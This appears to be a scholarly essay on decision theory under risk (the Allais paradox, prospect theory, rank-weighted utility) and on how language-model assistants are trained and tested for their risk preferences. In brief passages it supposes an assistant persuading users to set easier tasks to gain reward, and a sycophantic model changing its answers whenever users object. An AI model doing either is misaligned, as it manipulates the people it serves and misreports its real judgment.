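An assistant built on a language model may also have its own expectations about people. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that language models, when asked to predict people's choices among gambles, predicted much more rational choices than people actually make, where "rational" means choosing the highest average payout. The tests date from 2024, so newer models may do better. An assistant with this tendency might wrongly predict that the sample chooser would pick B.

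Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against treating any formal theory of risk as a true description of a user. Different theories fit different people, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They also think hypothetical choices among lotteries are poor data, because the results vary with the method and the size of the prizes. They recommend relying more on people's actual behaviour and on their own reports of how willing they are to take risks in general.

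This is sensible advice for an assistant that books flights, which may need only a rough idea of how cautious the user is. But the sample chooser's assistant needs to know whether its user has a curved utility function, fears regret or gives extra weight to bad results, and it can't work that out from her describing herself as "fairly cautious".

### Training methods based on prospect theory

One popular method of training language models takes its name from the psychologists behind prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization in *KTO* (2024). It doesn't require people to compare pairs of responses, only to label single responses as desirable or undesirable. Let r measure how much more likely the model has become to produce a response than it was before this training (on a logarithmic scale), and let z₀ be a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) gives the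 loss, which training tries to reduce, as

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a desirable response,
- λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)) for an undesirable one.

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here β controls how steep the curve is, and the two λs set how much each kind of label counts. Training therefore makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

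The curve comes from prospect theory's account of gains and losses. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, explains that σ stands in for a value function that flattens out as gains or losses grow. But the formula averages the loss over the training examples without any probability weighting, so it leaves out the part of prospect theory that breaks the independence axiom. Its reference point depends on how far the model has moved, on average, from where it started, whereas in Joyce's explanation of Allais's choices the reference point is a sum of money that someone has come to regard as hers.

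Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that losses of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases. They train the model to maximise the curved value directly, which formally treats the biases as part of what people want. If they regarded the biases as errors, they could use the curve to infer what people really want and then discard the curve.

The curve probably doesn't reflect any person's bias, though. The people who supply the labels only say whether a response is desirable. They don't choose between gambles, and the designer sets the shape of the curve. The curve's technical effect on training could explain good results without any appeal to human psychology. Where β(r − z₀) is 4, its slope is only about 7% of the slope at the reference point, so responses that the model already handles well have little further effect on training. Desirable responses that the model finds very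 unlikely also have little effect, and some of these may be mislabelled. *MR-Align* (2025) uses the method to make reasoning models more factual, a task that doesn't involve anyone's attitude to gains and losses.

A designer who built all of prospect theory into an assistant would have to decide whether the assistant should correct people or imitate them. Suppose a user with linear utility takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 because she treats 80% as if it were 60%. An assistant that treats this weighting as an error will take the gamble for her, since the gamble pays $3,200 on average, while one that treats the weighting as part of what she wants will take the $3,000.

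### Whose attitude to risk to adopt

Even if people may reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, an assistant should not necessarily adopt its user's. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks which treatment to choose for a patient when one will certainly shorten her life by two years and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens her life by only 1.8 years on average, but a patient with squared weighting would still refuse it, because to her the gamble is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain.

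Thoma distinguishes three answers. On the *deferential* view, the decision-maker should use the patient's attitude to risk. On the *permissive* view, any rational attitude is acceptable, including the decision-maker's own. On the *required* view, there is one correct attitude for choosing on behalf of others, such as neutrality or great caution. Intuitions conflict. Buchak thinks we must defer to the other person's attitude if we know it, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more conservative for others than they would be for themselves. How people actually choose doesn't settle the question either, since a meta-analysis Thoma cites found that people's choices for others had little to do with what they predicted the others would choose.

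Clatterbuck and colleagues tie the question of whether an assistant should adopt its user's attitude to risk to the kind of assistant it is. A *proxy agent* represents its user, writing emails and arranging meetings in her name, so it should take risks as she would. An *off-the-shelf tool* only has to produce good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk or offer several to choose from, as pension providers do with conservative and aggressive portfolios. They also tie deference to whether the user cares about risk for its own sake. If she is cautious only as a strategy for getting what she wants, they suggest, an assistant that gets it for her by another strategy may serve her just as well.

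This last step needs more argument. Buchak regards attitudes to risk as strategies and still thinks we should defer to them. The adviser's client may have no complaint once the gamble has paid off, but the adviser had to decide before anyone knew that it would. At that point, whether the gamble was a good way to pursue the client's goals depended on how much weight to give the worst case, which her attitude to risk settles.

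When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The limit to reasonable attitudes matters because an attitude can be coherent without being reasonable (Buchak 2017, *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*). Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is consistent, but gives the worst case too much weight. To support her principle, Buchak imagines a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but he doesn't need it to mend the seatbelts and arrive late.

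Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this carries over to cases such as investment. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses the chance of a better retirement, which is also a harm. Treating that harm as less important than an equally large loss is already risk-averse, so the argument for caution is partly circular.

Choosing for many people at once creates a further conflict. Suppose an assistant acts for two customers who both value money at face value but square the probability of winning when they value a gamble. It can get them $40 each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets $100 and which gets nothing. Each customer values the toss at $25 and prefers the $40. Yet the toss is certain to give them $100 in total, rather than $80. An assistant that maximizes the total must overrule both customers, though one that gives weight to equality has a reason not to. Thoma describes several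 theorems showing that, when people are not risk neutral, respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with choosing what is sure to turn out better.

For groups, Buchak proposes treating a society like a gamble. On this view, someone who did not know which position in society they would occupy should be cautious, and so give extra weight to the worst positions. Suppose a policy leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7. The average is 4.01, slightly better than giving everyone 4. With squared weighting, the policy is worth only 3.10, much worse than giving everyone 4. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference talk that taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among many are closely connected problems.

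The proposal has met strong objections. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that when policies have uncertain results, Buchak's approach can go against what every rational individual prefers, and can even favour options that guarantee a worse distribution. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. So an assistant with millions of users can't just take a theory designed for one person and apply it to all of them together.

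### Whether an assistant should maximise expected utility at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the aim of finding a person's utility function and maximising it. Like Levi, they think that rational people can leave some options unranked. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or make them equal, so an assistant that relied on it might steer her towards an answer she had not reached. They also argue that for many utility functions, finding the best choice takes an impractical amount of computation.

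Giving the assistant a separate reward function for each task would not be enough, because if it adds up its rewards across tasks, it can gain by persuading the user to set easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should have complete preferences within each task but none between different sequences of tasks, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

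Most of this is an argument against completeness, and someone can accept it while still thinking that choosing A with D is a mistake. It bears on independence only indirectly, through decision-tree separability. Gustafsson's case for independence also relies on that principle, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps cast doubt on it.

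Their positive proposal is more useful to the sample chooser's assistant. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to the systems' role and to pay attention to the reasons behind people's preferences. The chooser might say that she picked A because she would never have forgiven herself for losing a million, because she wanted to be sure of something, or because she hadn't noticed that both options paid the same on 89 tickets. Each reason points to a different row of the assistant's table, and a record of her choices would show none of them. People's explanations are not always this clear, as Oliver's study of health choices showed.

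A good human adviser would not exchange a client's certain million for a gamble without asking her, and an AI assistant could follow the same standard. But if the assistant waits to ask until the offer arrives, she will learn about the million and can then regret losing it. The assistant can avoid telling her about it only by asking for general instructions beforehand.

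## What tests of language models show

An assistant built on a language model has its own habits of choice, whatever it has learned about its user's. We can test the assistant's habits for consistency without knowing the right answers. Similarly, we can detect a faulty cash register without knowing any prices, because, as Ku and colleagues note, the order in which items are scanned should not change the total. To test the sure-thing principle, an experimenter can give a model Allais's two problems and compare its choices.

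Language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick a word other than the most likely one. A single answer is therefore weak evidence. Suppose she asks each question 100 times in separate conversations, and the model chooses B 20 times and D 70 times. As with human subjects, slips that depend only on the gap in expected utility should produce B about as often as D. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the reversal is systematic.

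At a temperature of zero, repeating the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time, so the experimenter has to vary the wording and the order of the options instead. Order matters a great deal, because a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect Allais pattern if A and D are listed first in their pairs. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a small model, the instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B. It seemed to have no preference between bets with known and unknown odds, but it was largely picking whichever bet came first.

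### Following an instruction to maximise money

Tak and colleagues tested whether several families of models satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. For completeness, they swapped the order of two options and counted a changed answer as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three. For continuity, they offered a certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, varied the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points, and checked that the model switched only once. For independence, they compared the model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after mixing both with a third. Models complied more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

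The independence items provide little evidence about the models' own preferences, because the prompt includes the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain". In the printed example, one option has a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so anyone who respects stochastic dominance would choose it, including the sample chooser with squared weighting. Choosing it is therefore no evidence for expected utility over Buchak's theory. A model that chooses the second option has misread the gamble or ignored its instructions, which is a mistake on all three views.

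Other items in the study did not specify a goal. In these, Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, chose between certain sums of $10 to $100 and gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. It switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble paid more on average. Its fitted utility was close to linear in money, and its probability weights were close to linear too. A model that always behaved like this would choose B and D, which have the higher average prizes. But no gamble in this test had anything like B's 1% chance of winning nothing, which is where Allais's subjects stop choosing the higher average prize.

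Other models weight probabilities differently. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely. This is roughly the opposite of the inverse-S weighting usually found in people. The models' weighting would tend to make B more attractive, because they would treat a 99% chance of at least a million as even closer to certain.

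### Known and unknown odds

Although Qwen3-4B followed the averages closely, it strongly preferred known odds. In Tak and colleagues' sample question, one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 red and black balls in an unstated ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn wins $30. Most of the models in the study chose the urn with known odds almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

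This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks. Someone who suspects that the second urn has fewer than 25 red balls should choose the first, without breaking any axiom. To show a violation, the experimenter also has to offer $30 for a black ball, since the unknown urn can't be short of both colours. Even then, a bettor who thinks red and black equally likely sees an even chance of $30 in either urn, so she can choose the known urn every time just to break the tie. The experimenter could test for this by lowering the prize on the known urn to, say, $28 and seeing whether the model still chose it. Without that step, a rate near 100% shows that the model consistently chooses the known urn, but not how strongly it prefers it.

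In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences, including an Ellsberg question. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the larger, newer Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback partly explains why the more advanced models were more human-like. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility moved its answers only modestly towards the theory. Tak and colleagues found that newer models come closer to expected utility when they reason first, so more advanced models do not consistently move towards either human answers or expected utility.

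### Choosing in a single token

Reasoning can also hide the preference an experimenter wants to measure, because a model may work out the textbook answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore limited each of twelve models to a one-*token* answer, a token being the unit of text a model produces at each step. The models chose by letter between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation.

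Before producing a token, a model computes a score u for every token it could produce. It picks each token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. This is the Boltzmann rule from the previous section. With open models, an experimenter can read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices. If A scores 0.4 more than B, the model picks A over B 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the preferences from repeated answers.

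All twelve models were risk-averse, to varying degrees. They ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse on both measures. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

That last result violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a different axiom from independence. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on what else is on the menu, whereas the independence axiom concerns mixing the same lottery into both options. The sample chooser breaks the independence axiom but can satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since squared weighting gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the menu. Buchanan and Foster's investments also had no visible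 common consequence, because the models were given only averages and spreads, so the results don't test the sure-thing principle.

Language models can rank the same options differently depending on whether they are asked to choose between them or price them. A LessWrong post, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. In its example, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first lead but puts a higher price on the second. The post treats the leads as equal on average, though their expected values are $240 and $280. If choices and prices give different rankings, a model might satisfy independence on one and violate it on the other. The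 same problem complicates the human evidence on the common-ratio effect.

### Measuring how close a model comes

Helzner estimates a model's *sensitivity* to expected utility, a number α that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann rule, rather than classifying the model as rational or irrational. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on two tasks, one with insurance claims to prioritise and one with Ellsberg-style urns. Changing the temperature had a clear effect on α in two of the four model-task combinations, but the data did not support an effect in the other two.

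We cannot tell from a low α whether a language model is noisy or follows a different rule. A Boltzmann model fits the sample chooser's steady choices of A and D no better than coin tosses would. Helzner does not offer his urn study as a test of ambiguity aversion, because his model assumes that the chooser has one probability for each event.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training text. It also examines whether models value lotteries at their expected utility. According to Andrews's summary in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), larger models broadly do.

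A chooser can fit expected utility closely overall and still show Allais's pattern. Calculated from the sample chooser's actual utilities, the expected utilities of A, B, C and D differ from the values she assigns them under squared weighting by an average of 0.07. That is less than 5% of the distance between nothing and $5 million on her scale, yet she reverses her preference exactly as Allais described. We therefore need tests aimed at common consequences as well as a good overall fit.

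The claim that language models are coherent is disputed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) repeated the kind of forced-choice test behind that claim while systematically varying the details, and concluded that earlier work may have overstated the models' coherence. They too found less incoherence in models that had time to reason.

### Famous puzzles in the training text

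Direct tests of Allais's two choices on the models of 2026 are hard to find. They would also be hard to interpret, because many textbooks and articles discuss his numbers. A model that answers A and D may be repeating what people usually choose, and one that answers B and D may be repeating the textbook lesson.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an even older puzzle, the St Petersburg game, to show how much familiarity might matter. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with every further toss, so the average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of 28 models also named a finite price, with a median of $10.

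Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its average prize to $21, and 26 of the 28 models followed the average. Since at least half had offered $10 or less for the full game, at least a dozen must have offered more for the limited game than for the full one, even though the limited game never pays more and sometimes pays less. Recall would explain this well, if the models gave the usual human answer to the familiar puzzle and calculated when the puzzle changed. A general habit of naming modest sums when the average is infinite would also explain it.

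Experimenters can avoid famous examples by writing new ones. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) uses original scenarios with three options, and a version with all the natural language removed. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers ChatGPT and Qwen a lottery that pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, two invented currencies, with equal chances. The models choose first between the lottery and a certain 10 Tenits, then between the lottery and a certain 10 Tanas. Someone who obeys independence cannot strictly prefer the certain option both times. If she prefers 10 Tenits to the lottery, she must prefer 10 Tenits to 10 Tanas, and therefore the lottery to 10 Tanas. This pair of questions can therefore reveal a taste for certainty without using Allais's numbers.

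Choices between random gambles could also test independence. To measure attitudes to risk, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles over $0, $50 and $100. After each choice they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a new random one, so the chosen gambles gradually mapped the model's preferences. We could use such a map to test independence by plotting the gambles in a triangle, with a corner for each prize, and checking whether equally good gambles lie on parallel straight lines, as expected utility requires.

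There is even less evidence on the disjunction effect. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested GPT-5 for the *disjunction fallacy*, which is judging "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. GPT-5 made fewer kinds of error than people did. But the study tested probability judgements, not choices like those in Tversky and Shafir's experiments.

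### Training a model to comply

Andrews proposes penalties for inconsistency that developers could use in training as well as testing. In one version, a model repeatedly spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 if a particular event happens. Suppose a claim on rain costs 60 cents and a claim on dry weather 40 cents, and the model buys more claims on rain than on dry weather. Then the prices swap, and it buys more claims on dry weather than on rain. For a chooser who is not risk-seeking, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least 1.5 times as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least 1.5 times as likely as rain, so no single set of beliefs fits both.

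A theorem by Echenique and Saito extends this reasoning to any finite set of purchases. It gives conditions that hold if and only if some probabilities and some risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could have produced the purchases. The penalty measures how far a model's choices are from meeting these conditions, and it needs no human labels. Andrews reports no experiments of his own and knew of no study that had applied this kind of test to a language model. He also recommends keeping the model in one role for each set of questions, since a cautious pension adviser and a bold venture capitalist may choose differently.

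Whether such training would correct an error depends partly on what the model was supposed to do. A model told to maximise money that picks the smaller prize has made an error by any standard. If nobody has given the model a goal, someone who holds the mistake view could try Gilboa's test on it. But a model that has learned to agree with its users might change its choice whenever they object, so its revisions would be even harder to interpret than those of human subjects.

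The penalty also doesn't determine which answer should change. A model that chooses A and D could become consistent by switching from D to C, as Savage did, or from A to B. The first switch produces a cautious adviser, while the second produces one that gives up a certain million for a gamble. Savage treated the choice between them as a matter of taste, but training might produce either one without the developers intending it.

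On the richer-outcomes view, we first have to know who receives the prize. One of the Qwen models in Tak and colleagues' study, asked to choose between $20 and $30, wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. If nobody receives the prize, nobody can regret losing it. But if the model is choosing for a user, her regret or sense of fairness belongs in the outcomes, and a penalty that treats every "$0" as the same would train the model to ignore something she cares about.

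On the weaker-axiom view, the penalty may be wrong. Andrews notes that some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity, and that training for full expected utility would remove that aversion. Tests for weaker standards, such as maxmin expected utility, exist for finite sets of choices. A developer who chooses which standard the penalty enforces therefore sides with either Savage or Ellsberg before training begins.

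It is also unclear how settled a model's attitude to risk is before anyone tries to correct it. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled. Zhu and colleagues made Gemma more or less willing to gamble by adding a vector to its internal activations. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to closely match chosen levels of risk aversion. If an attitude disappears when the prompt changes, it is probably not a value worth protecting. But developers' ability to replace an attitude doesn't show that the new one is better for the people the model serves.

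Consistency also does not make a goal acceptable. If a set of preferences satisfies the independence axiom, so does its reverse, so an agent that tries to cure as few patients as possible can satisfy the axiom as well as one that tries to cure as many as possible. Echenique and Saito's conditions require an agent to prefer more money to less, but an embezzler meets that requirement too. Andrews stresses that a model can pass all of these tests with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Training such a model to be more consistent could make it better at achieving its goals.
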